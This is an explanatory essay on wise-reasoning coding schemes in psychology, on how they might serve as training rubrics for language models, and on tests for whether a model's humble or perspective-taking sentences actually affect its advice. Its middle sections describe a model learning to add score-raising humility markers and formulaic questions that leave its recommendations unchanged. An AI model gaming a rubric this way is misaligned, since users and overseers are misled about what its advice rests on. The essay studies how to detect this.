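# Performative humility and perspective-taking in language models trained on wise-reasoning rubrics

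## How wise reasoning is scored, and how a score becomes a training reward

Psychologists use the term "wise reasoning" for the way people think through problems that have no correct answer to look up, such as a quarrel between siblings over money or a choice between a job and a family. They measure it by looking for a handful of features in what a person says, and mostly leave aside whether the person chose well. The features include admitting the limits of one's knowledge, paying attention to how things look to other people, and being aware that circumstances change. The criteria are called a wise-reasoning coding scheme, and a phrase or passage that earns credit under the scheme is called a marker.

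Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also grade text against lists of criteria, called rubrics. They use the grades to train the model to produce more of the answers that score well. A developer who wanted a wiser model could use a coding scheme from psychology as the rubric. The model might then learn to consider other people's circumstances when it gives advice. Or it might learn that sentences opening with "I may be missing something" raise its score, and add them without changing its advice. The coding scheme may not distinguish between these outcomes, because it scores sentences and both can produce the same kind.

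### What earns credit

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and his colleagues based their scheme on older theories of adult development and wisdom. Some of their test material comes from "Dear Abby", an American advice column. In one letter, a wife complains about her sister-in-law Dawn, who chose and ordered a headstone for her dead parents on her own and now expects her two brothers to pay their share. The wife thinks the brothers owe nothing, but she knows she will face endless complaints if they refuse. *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) prints people's answers to this letter, with one low-scoring and one high-scoring answer for each of four features.

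Intellectual humility means recognizing that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong. The high-scoring speaker said the outcome "really depends on the personalities of the people involved, which I don't know". The low-scoring speaker was sure that the brothers would eventually give in and help to pay.

Recognition of change, which Grossmann groups with uncertainty, means seeing that a situation may develop in several ways and that advice may have to change with it. One participant began, "Many things can happen as this situation unfolds," and listed some: the brothers pay and the wife resents it, they refuse and Dawn accepts that, or only one of them pays. A low-scoring participant saw little going on and doubted that there was any significant outcome.

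Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks to the other people in it. Here, one answer earned credit for pointing out that one person may feel bound to honor parents with a stone, another may see no need for anything, and a third may not have the money. The low-scoring answer also guessed at what the brothers were thinking, but it considered only one explanation, that they would have come up with the money earlier if the stone had mattered to them.

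The speaker who scored high on search for compromise expected the brothers to see that some kind of headstone mattered and to contribute something, though perhaps less than Dawn had hoped. The speaker who scored low said Dawn should pay the bill because she had gone ahead without anyone's agreement.

*Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2017) lists one more feature, the outsider's viewpoint, which means looking at the conflict as an uninvolved person would. An invented example is "A neighbor watching all this would wonder why nobody settled on a price first."

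The speaker who lost credit for humility and the speaker who won credit for compromise made nearly the same forecast, that the brothers would pay something. The speaker who left Dawn with the bill took a position that plenty of fair-minded people would share. So the marks depend on how a speaker reaches a view and how firmly he or she holds it, and hardly at all on the view itself. The psychologists intend this. In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, Grossmann and Brienza (2018) write that wise reasoning need not favor any single solution. They illustrate this with a second letter, in which a wife wants her husband to stop playing political news clips to their guests. The wise approach they sketch starts from what she may not know about his motives and allows that he behaved differently in the past and may do so again. It then considers what the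 friends want and how to balance that with what he wants, without telling her what to do. A person who is merely intelligent, and thinking mainly of herself, might instead list the evenings he has spoiled, which would probably make him more stubborn.

### Raters and transcripts

The scores in the headstone case come from an interview procedure that Grossmann's group has used in studies published since 2010. A participant reads a letter, or an invented newspaper article about a conflict between groups in an unfamiliar country. The interviewer then asks what will happen next, why, and what people should do about it. The participant thinks aloud, and trained coders later score the answer feature by feature. The questions don't mention humility, compromise or anybody's point of view, so a participant who brings these up does so unprompted.

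Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, describe one round of such interviews. Between 2007 and 2009, the researchers drew names at random from the telephone directory of a Michigan county. The 199 people who completed both the interviews and a set of cognitive tests ranged from the nonworking poor to the affluent. Each read three real letters of 145 to 180 words, about trouble between siblings, between friends and between spouses.

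Rating scales differ between studies. Grossmann and Ethan Kross, in work published in 2014, scored wise reasoning from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, which relates brain activity to the advice people give, used a scale from 0 (no instance of the feature) to 4 (an answer that fully met the criterion). Its two raters did not know the purpose of the experiment. They practiced on sample transcripts until their scores agreed well, then rated each participant's advice on four dilemmas.

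On the real material, the raters' intraclass correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Agreement on humility varied least, from 0.74 to 0.80 across the four dilemmas. Perspective-taking reached 0.92 on one dilemma but only 0.67 on two others, so how well two trained raters agreed depended a good deal on the dilemma. In *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, where the raters were two undergraduates, a related statistic (Cronbach's alpha) was above 0.82 for every criterion. The researchers in that study then added the ratings for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking into one wisdom score. Adding them is convenient, but it allows a high rating on one feature to make up for a low rating on another.

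Brienza and colleagues acknowledge that coding by hand has drawbacks. Training raters and reading transcripts takes a great deal of time, which keeps samples small or moderate. Researchers have also written separate codebooks for dilemmas between individuals, conflicts between groups and reflections on an election. These overlap in broad content but differ in their specific categories, which makes scores hard to compare across studies. However, a coder with a codebook for one story can judge whether a remark about other people's views fits the people in that story, which is harder to do with a single all-purpose rubric.

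An older scheme, the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm of Paul Baltes and colleagues, has participants think aloud about short problems, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) lists its five criteria: factual knowledge about the issue, procedural knowledge (how to deal with it), lifespan contextualism (seeing the problem within the different settings and stages of a life), value relativism (accepting that people's values and goals differ), and the recognition and management of uncertainty. Grossmann's list has no counterpart to the two knowledge criteria, so a speaker who was humble and even-handed but knew nothing about teenagers or families would score lower on the Berlin criteria than on Grossmann's. Raters can also find the Berlin criteria hard to apply. In *How to measure wisdom*, which compares five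 measures, the correlation between raters was only 0.47 for lifespan contextualism and 0.53 for uncertainty, below the values in earlier studies.

### Asking people about their own reasoning

Brienza and colleagues' Situated Wise Reasoning Scale uses no raters. Respondents recall one specific disagreement from the past few months with a friend or workmate, and answer questions about where it happened, how it went, and what they thought and felt. They then use a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") to rate 21 statements about what they did as the situation unfolded.

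| Feature | Statements | What one of them describes |
|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4 | Putting oneself in the other person's shoes |
| Change, and the several ways a situation may unfold | 4 | Looking for different solutions as things developed |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | Double-checking whether one's own opinion might be incorrect |
| Search for compromise and resolution | 5 | Trying to find a way to accommodate both sides |
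| Outsider's viewpoint | 4 | Wondering what one would think as somebody else watching |

The detour through a remembered quarrel has a reason. People who rate their own wisdom in general terms tend to flatter themselves, and the researchers hoped that a concrete episode would leave less room for it. (Whether high scores of either kind go with wise conduct is a separate matter.)

One step in the scale's construction matters for its use with language models. The researchers began with 46 statements, nine of them reverse-worded so that agreement would count against the respondent. In the statistical analysis, the reversed statements clustered with one another and did not line up with any particular feature of wise reasoning, apparently because respondents reacted to the negative wording. The researchers dropped them and cut the rest to 21 in further rounds. This was sound practice for a questionnaire,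 but every remaining statement describes something good that the respondent did, so a respondent loses no points for, say, brushing the other person's view aside. In rubric terms, all 21 are presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, and none are absence-based criteria, which penalize an error or an unwanted feature.

Several of the statements describe acts, such as taking the time to hear the other person's opinion before reaching a conclusion. A language model that replies to one letter has no recent quarrel to remember, so if it gave itself a 5 on that statement, it would be reporting an event that never happened. Researchers can reword the scale. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Chinese and American participants rated how useful each strategy would be for themselves or a friend in a relationship problem. Such ratings measure approval of wise reasoning, and a model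 could rate every strategy as useful without using any of them. The interview is easier to adapt to language models because it uses answers to dilemmas, which a model can always supply.

### The proposal to test machines the same way

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann and Yoshua Bengio, treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are hard to solve by calculation. They put most weight on metacognitive strategies, which a reasoner uses to manage other strategies. For example, a leading cardiologist realizes that a junior colleague knows more than she does about a patient's history, and consults him. They argue that current AI systems are weak at metacognition, which raises the question of how anyone would recognize an improvement.

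They consider several existing kinds of test before making their own suggestion. Calibration tests check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Their methods are well developed, but they suit well-defined laboratory questions better than problems like family quarrels. Many tasks from psychology experiments record only the outcome, whereas wisdom lies in the reasoning behind it. Expert judges can assess reasoning, but someone then has to turn their opinions into numbers.

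Johnson and colleagues would start from the tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The AI system would get a social dilemma, or a choice between options with no common measure, and reflect on the next steps. Human raters, such as experts, would score the reflection on criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. Other models could score it instead, provided their scores converge. The scenarios should be new and detailed; elsewhere in the article, the researchers warn that tasks discussed in the literature turn up in training data. The headstone letter, which has published model answers, is an obvious case. They also want dilemmas that an AI agent could face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. They regard this testing as a start, not a substitute for experience with a system in the real world.

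Requiring model raters to agree with human experts is sensible, but it guarantees less than it may seem to. If a model and an expert give the same marks, they have probably noticed the same things in the text, but they may also have made the same mistakes. Much depends on how the written criteria define a feature. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label political comments according to a set of definitions. A comment counts as intellectually humble if it shows signs of any item on a list, and one item is acknowledging personal beliefs, which means stating an opinion in the first person, with words like "I" or "My", and without contempt. That may work well enough for sorting large numbers of comments by people who have never seen the definition, but a writer who had learned it could earn the label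 just by phrasing an opinion that way.

### From marks to reward

A score becomes a reward when a developer uses it to train the model. This is usually done with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from grades on its own attempts.

It relies on the fact that a language model does not have one fixed answer to a question. At each point in a text the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks among them partly by chance, so the same letter can produce a different reply each time. In rubric training the model first writes several replies to the same prompt. A judge, which is usually another language model because the volume of text is far too large for people, then reads each reply next to the rubric and decides for every criterion whether the reply meets it. Each criterion carries a weight that the developer has chosen, and the weighted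 marks add up to a single number, the reward for that reply. Finally the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its probabilities, so that replies like the higher-scoring ones become a little more likely and replies like the lower-scoring ones a little less. Then the next prompt comes up. A training run repeats the cycle many thousands of times. (The formula for the reward can wait.)

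Take the headstone letter again, with an invented rubric that gives 3 points each for intellectual humility and perspective-taking and 2 each for recognition of change and search for compromise. Suppose the model writes three replies:

- The brothers never agreed to this headstone and owe nothing. The judge finds no markers, and the reward is 0.
- The brothers should offer Dawn what they would have paid for a plain stone. That is a compromise, worth 2.
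- The brothers should offer Dawn what they would have paid for a plain stone. The reply adds that an outsider cannot know what the siblings said to one another over six years, and that Dawn may have acted out of guilt. The reward is 8.

The average is a little over 3, so the update makes the third reply more likely and the other two less likely. The second and third replies give the wife the same advice, and the six-point difference comes entirely from the sentence added to the third. But the algorithm receives only the total scores, not which words earned the points, so it raises the probability of the whole third reply, including the advice. The features that winning replies share emerge only over many prompts, and the model ends up producing those features more often.

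Johnson and colleagues note more generally that training typically defines success by a model's outputs, not its reasoning, and that "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". They outline some training methods that might avoid this problem.

A developer who turns a coding scheme into a rubric also has to make decisions that psychologists could leave open. The Waterloo group kept roughly the same number of statements for each feature so that no feature would dominate the total, but a rubric needs explicit weights, such as 3 for humility and 2 for compromise. A rater's 4 out of 7 often becomes a yes or no. Where trained raters agreed only moderately, as they did about perspective-taking on some dilemmas, some of a judge model's scores will have little basis, and training will use those scores too.

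The larger difference is that a model's scores change its later replies. The people in Michigan talked to an interviewer once, without knowing what the coders would look for, and were scored afterwards, so the scores could not affect what they said. A model in rubric training usually doesn't see the rubric either, but every score alters its parameters.

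## What makes an expression of humility or perspective-taking performative

The sentence about what an outsider cannot know and Dawn's possible guilt added six points to one headstone reply's score, but the reply made the same plain-stone offer as the version without it. A single letter is not enough to tell whether the sentence was empty. Suppose the wife had mentioned that the brothers once promised to split the cost of a headstone three ways. If the model would then have told them to pay a full third, its advice depended on what the siblings had said, and the admission was relevant. If it would have recommended the plain-stone offer anyway, the sentence only raised the score.

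A marker is decision-relevant when the consideration it names affects the recommendation, the confidence behind it or the next step taken. A marker is performative when a person or model produces it because someone rewards or expects it, and it is not decision-relevant. Both conditions have to hold. A model may admit ignorance only because training rewarded such admissions, but if it then holds back a recommendation until the missing fact is in, the admission is not performative. The word implies no intent to deceive. (Philosophers of language use "performative" differently, for utterances such as "I promise" that carry out an act.)

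### Lies, courtesies, probabilities and feelings

Lying means asserting what you believe to be false, but many performative markers are true. For instance, the model really did not know what Dawn and her brothers had said to one another. Such markers are closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to language models, arguing that training on human preferences rewards whatever impresses the rater, so a system can produce bullshit without anyone intending it.

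DeVilling, though, criticizes the opposite fault, arguing that raters mark down "I don't know" and so models learn to sound sure of things they have no evidence for. The essay offers illustrations but no new experiments. A rubric that rewards humility would reverse the incentive, but the indifference could remain, and "I may be wrong" could be as loosely tied to the evidence as the confident answers were.

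Courtesies are harder to separate from performative markers, because people also produce them on cue. A train passenger who says "I could be wrong, but I think that's my seat" while holding her ticket has no doubt that the seat is hers. She misleads nobody, because everyone knows the convention. Her phrase becomes a performative marker only if a coder scores it as a sign of intellectual humility. Some psychologists think of humility as partly a social lubricant. Ballantyne, in *Recent work on intellectual humility*, argues that this mistakes a consequence of humility for its nature, which is to help a person manage evidence in the search for truth. Baehr (2022) gives the social side more weight and holds that owning one's limitations is robustly interpersonal, but attributes some of the agreeable qualities people associate with humility to other virtues. On either view, softening a claim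 is different from doubting it.

A stated probability is performative when the adviser would recommend the same thing, with the same precautions, at 60 percent as at 95. This is different from being badly calibrated. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70 percent confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every answer as plain fact. The model's wording is misleading even though its calibration is perfect. Conversely, someone who is 70 percent sure that a roof will last the winter, and is right about such things only half the time, is overconfident. But her estimate isn't performative if the other 30 percent leads her to set money aside for repairs.

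An observer can check whether advice changes with the facts without settling whether the model feels doubt, so calling a marker performative makes no claim about the model's experience, if it has any. DeVilling takes the same approach, proposing to assess a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model.

### What humility requires besides words

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines the trait as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. To own a limitation, a person has to believe she has it and attribute its bad results to it. She also has to admit it when appropriate, care about it, and react with regret or dismay, not hostility, when it shows.

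An interview mainly records what people admit about their limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues describe several people who have only part of the profile of humility. One man acknowledges that his most cherished beliefs leave out some of the relevant evidence, but he keeps drawing conclusions from them as if they were knowledge. He doesn't look for more information, and he would dismiss contrary evidence without a fair hearing. A university sophomore agrees with every weakness his teachers point out but doesn't care about any of them. Both could sound humble in an interview. The first man is the closest human counterpart to a model that produces performative markers, because his admission has no effect on what he infers. Someone who owned the same limitation would draw inferences more hesitantly, seek more information and consider the counter-evidence, and an observer could look for each of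 these behaviors.

Accurate self-knowledge, which other philosophers treat as central to humility, isn't enough for it either. *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* (Big Questions Online, 2012) argues that people can assess their own talents correctly and still lack humility. Whitcomb and colleagues give a sharper example of a man who rightly believes that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified but holds forth on politics and economics anyway.

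DeVilling proposes that the core of humility for a language model is modest assertion, which means claiming no more than one's evidence supports, and credits the idea to Linda Zagzebski and to Robert Roberts and Jay Wood. But the definition by Roberts and Wood that Whitcomb and colleagues quote is mostly about having an unusually low concern for the importance that comes with being thought talented, and tending not to claim unwarranted intellectual entitlements because of one's supposed superiority. Someone like that would probably assert things modestly, since expecting others to take one's word is a kind of entitlement. Ballantyne's survey includes a closer match, an account of humility about religious beliefs that includes discretion in asserting them.

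It is reasonable to want modest assertion from a model, and it prevents much false confidence. But it applies only to how each claim is worded, not to what the speaker does next. An adviser could properly write that an old woman would "probably" be safer living with her daughter, then recommend selling the old woman's flat by the end of the month.

Aristotle distinguished doing what a virtuous person does from doing it out of virtue. According to *Developing intellectual humility* (Musholt et al., 2026), acting out of the virtue of humility means acting humbly at the right time, in the right amount, toward the right people and for the right reasons, such as wanting to get closer to the truth and not just to look good. Whitcomb and colleagues give the example of a greedy manager whose corporation values humility. He needs high ratings from his employees, so he sets out to acquire the dispositions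 of a humble person, and succeeds. They conclude that he is humble but that his humility is not an intellectual virtue, because he wants wealth and rank and has no love of knowledge.

The manager is a useful test of the definition because a model in rubric training is in a similar position. Without the second condition, all humility learned in this training would count as performative, because reward produced it. As long as the manager acts on what he admits, his admissions are decision-relevant and don't count as performative, whatever he hopes to gain by them. This standard is lower than Aristotle's, and it leaves out the regret and dismay on Whitcomb and colleagues' list, which nobody knows how to look for in a language model.

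The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) argues that an account of modesty based only on outward behavior could not tell true modesty from false, because people who are not modest can act as if they were. This seems right about sincerity, and no test of advice will separate the greedy manager from a colleague who does the same things for love of the truth. But an observer who can change the circumstances and watch what happens knows much more than one who hears only a few modest remarks, because the first can at least find out whether the remarks make any difference.

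### Three tests and a letter to try them on

Suppose a woman asks an advice service whether she should move her 82-year-old mother into her spare room, and two language models answer. Her mother lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. The woman says her brother is against the move but doesn't explain why.

The formulaic answer reads, "I can't know everything about your family, and your brother will have his own perspective. Things may also change over time. But two falls are serious, and your mother's safety has to come first. Move her in, and be gentle with your brother."

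The conditional answer is, "You don't say why your brother objects, so I'd ring him this week to find out before doing anything. If your mother has told him she wants to stay put, I'd get rails and an alarm fitted and leave her where she is for now. If he thinks you'll wear yourself out, I'd try it for three months and agree which weekends he takes. If he's worried about what happens to the flat, I'd move her in and sort out the flat separately."

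A judge with a yes-or-no rubric could easily give both answers full marks for humility and perspective-taking. The formulaic answer may even score higher on recognition of change, because it mentions change outright.

The changed-fact test consists of altering the fact that the answer calls uncertain and checking whether the advice moves. Here the fact is the brother's reason. A researcher writes it into the letter, in several versions, and puts each version to both models afresh. The results might look like this:

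| What the woman writes about her brother | Advice from the formulaic model | Advice from the conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| He is against the move (original letter) | Move her in | Ask him why first |
| Their mother told him she wants to stay in her flat | Move her in | Fit rails and an alarm, and leave her there for now |
| He thinks his sister will wear herself out | Move her in | Try it for three months, with weekends shared |
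| He is worried about what happens to the flat | Move her in | Move her in, and settle the flat separately |
| He is against the move, and is 54 instead of 51 | Move her in | Ask him why first |

The researcher has to run the model on the edited letters and can't rely on the conditional answer alone. A model could write "if your mother wants to stay" and still recommend the move when told that she does.

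The row about the brother's age is there because a model's replies vary by chance, and because a model may react to any edit at all. Some changes of advice would turn up even if the brother's reason meant nothing to it. To allow for that, the result can take the form of a difference:

D = P(advice changes | named fact changes) − P(advice changes | irrelevant fact changes)

P is the proportion of cases in which the advice changes, and the vertical bar means "when". Suppose the researcher has 100 letters of this kind and makes two edited copies of each, one that changes the fact the model called uncertain and one that makes a trivial change. If the advice changes in 72 of the first set of copies and 10 of the second, D is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. For a formulaic model, the figures might be 12 and 10, which gives a D of 0.02.

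These numbers are invented, and the measure is only an illustration. It has no established threshold above which advice counts as responsive. Anyone who used it would have to decide what counts as a change of advice, preferably by showing raters only the recommendations, without the expressions of humility around them. The measure also doesn't account for the direction of the change, so a model that recommended the move only when the mother wanted to stay would get a high D for bad advice. A high D would show that the brother's reasons affect the advice, but not that the sentence about them does. A blunt model that never admitted ignorance could also have a high D.

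In the removal test, the researcher takes the marker out of the answer and checks whether the decision changes. If the answer is already finished, the researcher can do this by reading it. The formulaic answer makes the same recommendation without its first two sentences. But removing the remark about the missing reason from the conditional answer, along with the branches that depend on it, leaves only "Ring him this week", with no purpose for the call and no advice on what to do afterwards.

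With a language model the researcher can go further, because the model writes each word based on the words before it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researcher can delete the marker from that reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the conditional model now tells the woman to go ahead, the deleted line was probably what kept it from saying so before. This test also needs a comparison, such as deleting an unimportant line of similar length, because the continuation may differ by chance. A marker that comes after the recommendation cannot have affected it, at least not as written text.

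An unchanged decision after a deletion is weaker evidence than a changed one. The model may have taken the deleted reason directly from the letter, in which case its advice depends on that reason whether or not it writes the sentence. It may also write the sentence again. An unchanged decision should therefore count against a marker mainly when the result of the changed-fact test is also near zero.

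The third test is whether the marker appears equally often where no humility is warranted. Suppose another woman writes that her mother has asked to move in with her and that her brother is delighted. The mother's tenancy agreement requires 30 days' notice, the mother wants to leave on June 30, and the woman asks for the last day to give notice. The conditional model should just count back 30 days and give the date. If the formulaic model opens with "I can't know everything about your family" about as often here as it does with the first letter, readers can't use the phrase to tell which letter had something missing.

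This test matches a requirement in Whitcomb and colleagues' account of humility, in which a humble person thinks of their limitations only when the situation calls for it, while a servile person thinks of little else. A model's servility can be a problem without being performative. A model that found reasons for doubt in every letter, and weakened its advice each time, would have decision-relevant markers but be of little use. Another model might learn to put humble sentences only in letters about family quarrels, where raters expect them, without letting them affect its advice. It would pass the third test but fail the changed-fact test.

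One letter is too little evidence in any case. Psychologists distinguish humility as a state, shown in a particular situation, from humility as a trait. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the trait as a distribution of such states, and reports that in dealings with other people, the same person can vary more between occasions than people differ on average. A disposition in a model would likewise have to show up across many dilemmas, including some where nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone is scoring the response.

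Researchers should test humility and perspective-taking separately. Whitcomb and colleagues distinguish humility from open-mindedness, which characteristically involves considering alternative views, and note that a person can have either without the other. Likewise, a model might respond well to a brother's reasons but give an answer that doesn't reflect its own remarks about the limits of its knowledge.

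All three tests bear on whether a marker is decision-relevant. The other half of the definition, that the model produces the marker because someone rewards or expects it, needs different evidence. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the same model before and after rubric training. If the humble sentences become much more common but D doesn't change, the reward is the likely explanation.

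### Hard cases

Sometimes the right advice is the same however the uncertainty turns out. An adviser might tell the woman, "I don't know whether your mother's falls come from her new blood-pressure tablets or from her heart. Either way, she should see her doctor this week." Replacing the unknown cause with either the tablets or the heart doesn't change the advice, so D is zero for this fact. Yet the advice is good, and the remark about causes belongs in it because it explains why the adviser can be firm without knowing what is wrong. If one of the possible causes had been harmless, the adviser should have been less insistent, so considering the causes does affect how confidently the adviser should recommend the visit.

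A researcher can distinguish this case from a formulaic one by changing the fact to something outside the range the adviser had in mind. Suppose the doctor saw the mother yesterday, found that the tablets were to blame and changed them. The adviser should no longer recommend seeing a doctor this week. If the recommendation is still there, the sentence about causes probably had no effect on the advice. Because only some changes of fact ought to alter the advice, the researcher should decide which ones before the test and calculate D only from those. Otherwise the measure would penalize a sensible adviser for rightly keeping the same advice.

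Humility may also call for a question without changing the verdict. Suppose the conditional model had replied only, "Moving her in may well be right, but ask your brother what worries him before you arrange anything." The verdict is the same, but the next step has changed from arranging the move to asking the brother, which counts as an effect under the definition. A rater who recorded only "for" or "against" would miss it. Musholt and her co-authors mention the opposite case, a person who admits to needing more evidence for an opinion but fails to seek it.

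Questions can also become formulaic. A model that had learned that judges like them might end every reply with "Have you asked your brother how he feels?" One can test for this by answering the question and checking whether the model uses the answer. If the woman writes back that she has spoken to her brother and he is afraid she will have to give up her job, the next reply should address the job. If it only thanks her for sharing this and repeats the earlier advice, the question was formulaic.

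The most awkward case is a marker that helps the reader but played no part in the model's decision. Suppose a model recommends the move and adds, "Your brother may feel that you settled this without him." Tests find no effect of his feelings on the recommendation, its firmness or any step the model proposes, and the sentence appeared only after training began to reward perspective-taking. The sentence is performative by the definition, yet the woman may realize that it is true and make a much better phone call because of it.

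It seems better to accept that a performative marker can be worth having than to count anything useful to the reader as decision-relevant. Under that broader definition, the term would no longer separate a model that takes the brother into account from one that only mentions him. A developer might reasonably keep the sentence about him in the reply and give the model no credit for it as reasoning. How useful the sentence is depends partly on where else it appears. If the model also writes it to women whose brothers suggested the move, readers will soon learn to skip it.

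## Do high wise-reasoning scores predict wise conduct in people?

Studies find a weak link between people's wise-reasoning scores and their conduct, and most of the evidence for it is self-reported. The evidence comes from people because psychologists designed the coding schemes and questionnaires for them. If someone who admits doubt in an interview also stops to reconsider during an argument at home, the markers are at least a fair sign of a disposition.

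### Reliability and stability

Much of what psychologists know about the scores comes from Brienza and colleagues, who tested their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, the 21 statements about a remembered quarrel, in a project with 4,463 participants. The scale's internal consistency is high, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.90. Alpha is high when people who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree with the others, but it also rises with the number of statements. With 21 statements, an average correlation of only about 0.30 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.90.

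The statements correlate with each other well enough to justify a total score. But alpha doesn't measure whether a respondent would get the same total next year, or whether she did what she reports. Both thoughtful respondents and those who agree with anything flattering raise it.

The retest correlation bears more directly on whether wise reasoning is a lasting disposition. At least two years after the first survey, 290 people filled in the scale again, and their two scores correlated at 0.48, so the first score accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scored in the upper half the first time has about a two-in-three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two by luck. Scores are therefore partly stable, but a single score is a poor guide to an individual. Part of the change probably arises because the scale asks about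 a recent quarrel, and few people would have described the same one twice. Taking an outsider's viewpoint was the most stable feature, with a correlation of 0.66, while searching for compromise was the least stable, at 0.47.

The scale correlated at 0.19, 0.21 and 0.39 with three older wisdom questionnaires, on which people rate themselves in general terms. Even at 0.39, two measures share only about 15 percent of their variation, so a person who scores high on one may score about average on the other. Brienza and colleagues can partly defend their scale on the grounds that the older questionnaires also reflect impression management, the tendency to claim implausibly good behavior. Scores on those questionnaires correlated with impression management at 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.07 for the new scale. When the researchers reworded their own statements as claims about what a person is generally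 like, the correlation rose to 0.30.

A harder test compared people's reports about their reasoning with what raters found in their writing. In March 2014, participants read a summary of the conflict over Crimea, wrote down what they thought would happen and what people should do, and then used the 21 statements to describe how they had reasoned while writing. Two trained raters who did not know the hypotheses scored 202 participants' texts. The self-reports and the raters' scores were related, but the published statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.19. For the humility statements alone, the relation was not statistically significant. Brienza and colleagues note that self-ratings and observers' ratings of other personal characteristics agree about as poorly. Still, the agreement here was weak even though participants were describing how they had reasoned about a text they had just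 finished.

Newer work gives more reason to doubt that the scores measure one fixed trait. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, followed 499 North American adults for a year, asking them repeatedly how they had reasoned about bad experiences. How much they showed humility, took other perspectives, recognized change and sought compromise varied with the situation, and was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being. A model in which these four features influence one another fitted the data better than one with a single underlying quality, wisdom. The features were also related differently within a person than between people. For example, people who are humbler than average could also be keener on compromise, even if none of them seeks compromise more on their humbler days.

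Brienza and colleagues cite diary research from 2016 that found wise reasoning varies within one person about as much as established personality traits do. That is a lot, since most people are talkative on some days and quiet on others.

### Solomon's paradox

Some of the variation arises because people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was famous for his judgments but mismanaged his own life. In the original experiments (Grossmann and Kross, 2014), participants imagined that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Both younger and older adults showed less humility, less attention to other viewpoints and less interest in compromise when they imagined being betrayed themselves.

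In *The Wisdom in Virtue*, Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017) asked 267 students to think of a real conflict in a close relationship, randomly assigning each to choose one of their own or one of a friend's. The students described the conflict, imagined it getting worse, and then rated from 1 to 5 how useful each of 19 wise-reasoning strategies would be for resolving it. The average rating was 3.99 for friends' conflicts and 3.70 for their own, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The gap was widest for intellectual humility, at 3.94 against 3.52, so the students in effect thought that doubting one's own view would help their friends more than it would help them.

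The size of the gap depends on the sample and the design. In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) repeated the procedure with 399 adults and found 3.73 against 3.50, with a difference on all five features. But when Huynh and colleagues had 356 Americans rate both kinds of conflict, the gap for humility was smaller (3.79 against 3.67), and ratings of perspective-taking were nearly identical. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* compared Americans with Chinese participants and found a clearer gap among the Americans, perhaps because a close friend's quarrel feels more like one's own in China. All three papers measured how much people approved of the strategies, not whether they used them.

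Some people may not have the gap. In the student study, those who cared most about ideals such as contributing to others rated the strategies about equally useful for both kinds of conflict. Huynh and colleagues first reported the same result for their second sample, but after a published correction it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067), so the evidence comes mainly from one group of students.

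People tend to find it easier to reason wisely about other people's problems than about their own, a pattern known as Solomon's paradox. The interview procedure asks people to think aloud about strangers' letters to a newspaper, so their scores may overstate how wisely they would handle the same trouble in their own families. A language model that answers such letters always has the easier task, because the problems are someone else's.

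### Scores and conduct

Brienza and colleagues also tested whether high scorers behave differently. They expected high scorers to cooperate more, citing experiments on deliberation and cooperation by Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017). Participants first described a quarrel with a friend and filled in the scale. Some then played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each can gain by exploiting the other. In this version, the players fished in shared waters and chose either to trawl or to take a sustainable catch. Other participants decided how many chips to keep from a pot of 400, knowing that the researchers would double whatever was left after everyone's turn and split it among the group. In several samples, participants also marked on a checklist what they had done in the quarrel.

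| Choice or reported behavior | Correlation with the wise-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Took the sustainable catch | 0.17 |
| Left more chips for the group | 0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| Tried to solve the problem together | 0.24 |
| Looked for someone to hear both sides | 0.15 |
| Forgave the other person | 0.07 |
| Retaliated | −0.13 |
| Disengaged from the person or the situation | −0.11 |
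| Looked for an ally against the other person | 0.01 |

Almost all the correlations are in the expected direction, and those with behavior in the quarrel held when the researchers controlled for age, gender and the wish to look good. But a correlation of 0.17 means the score accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in who trawled. The players' pay in the games also did not depend on their choices, so Brienza and colleagues describe those choices as cooperative intentions.

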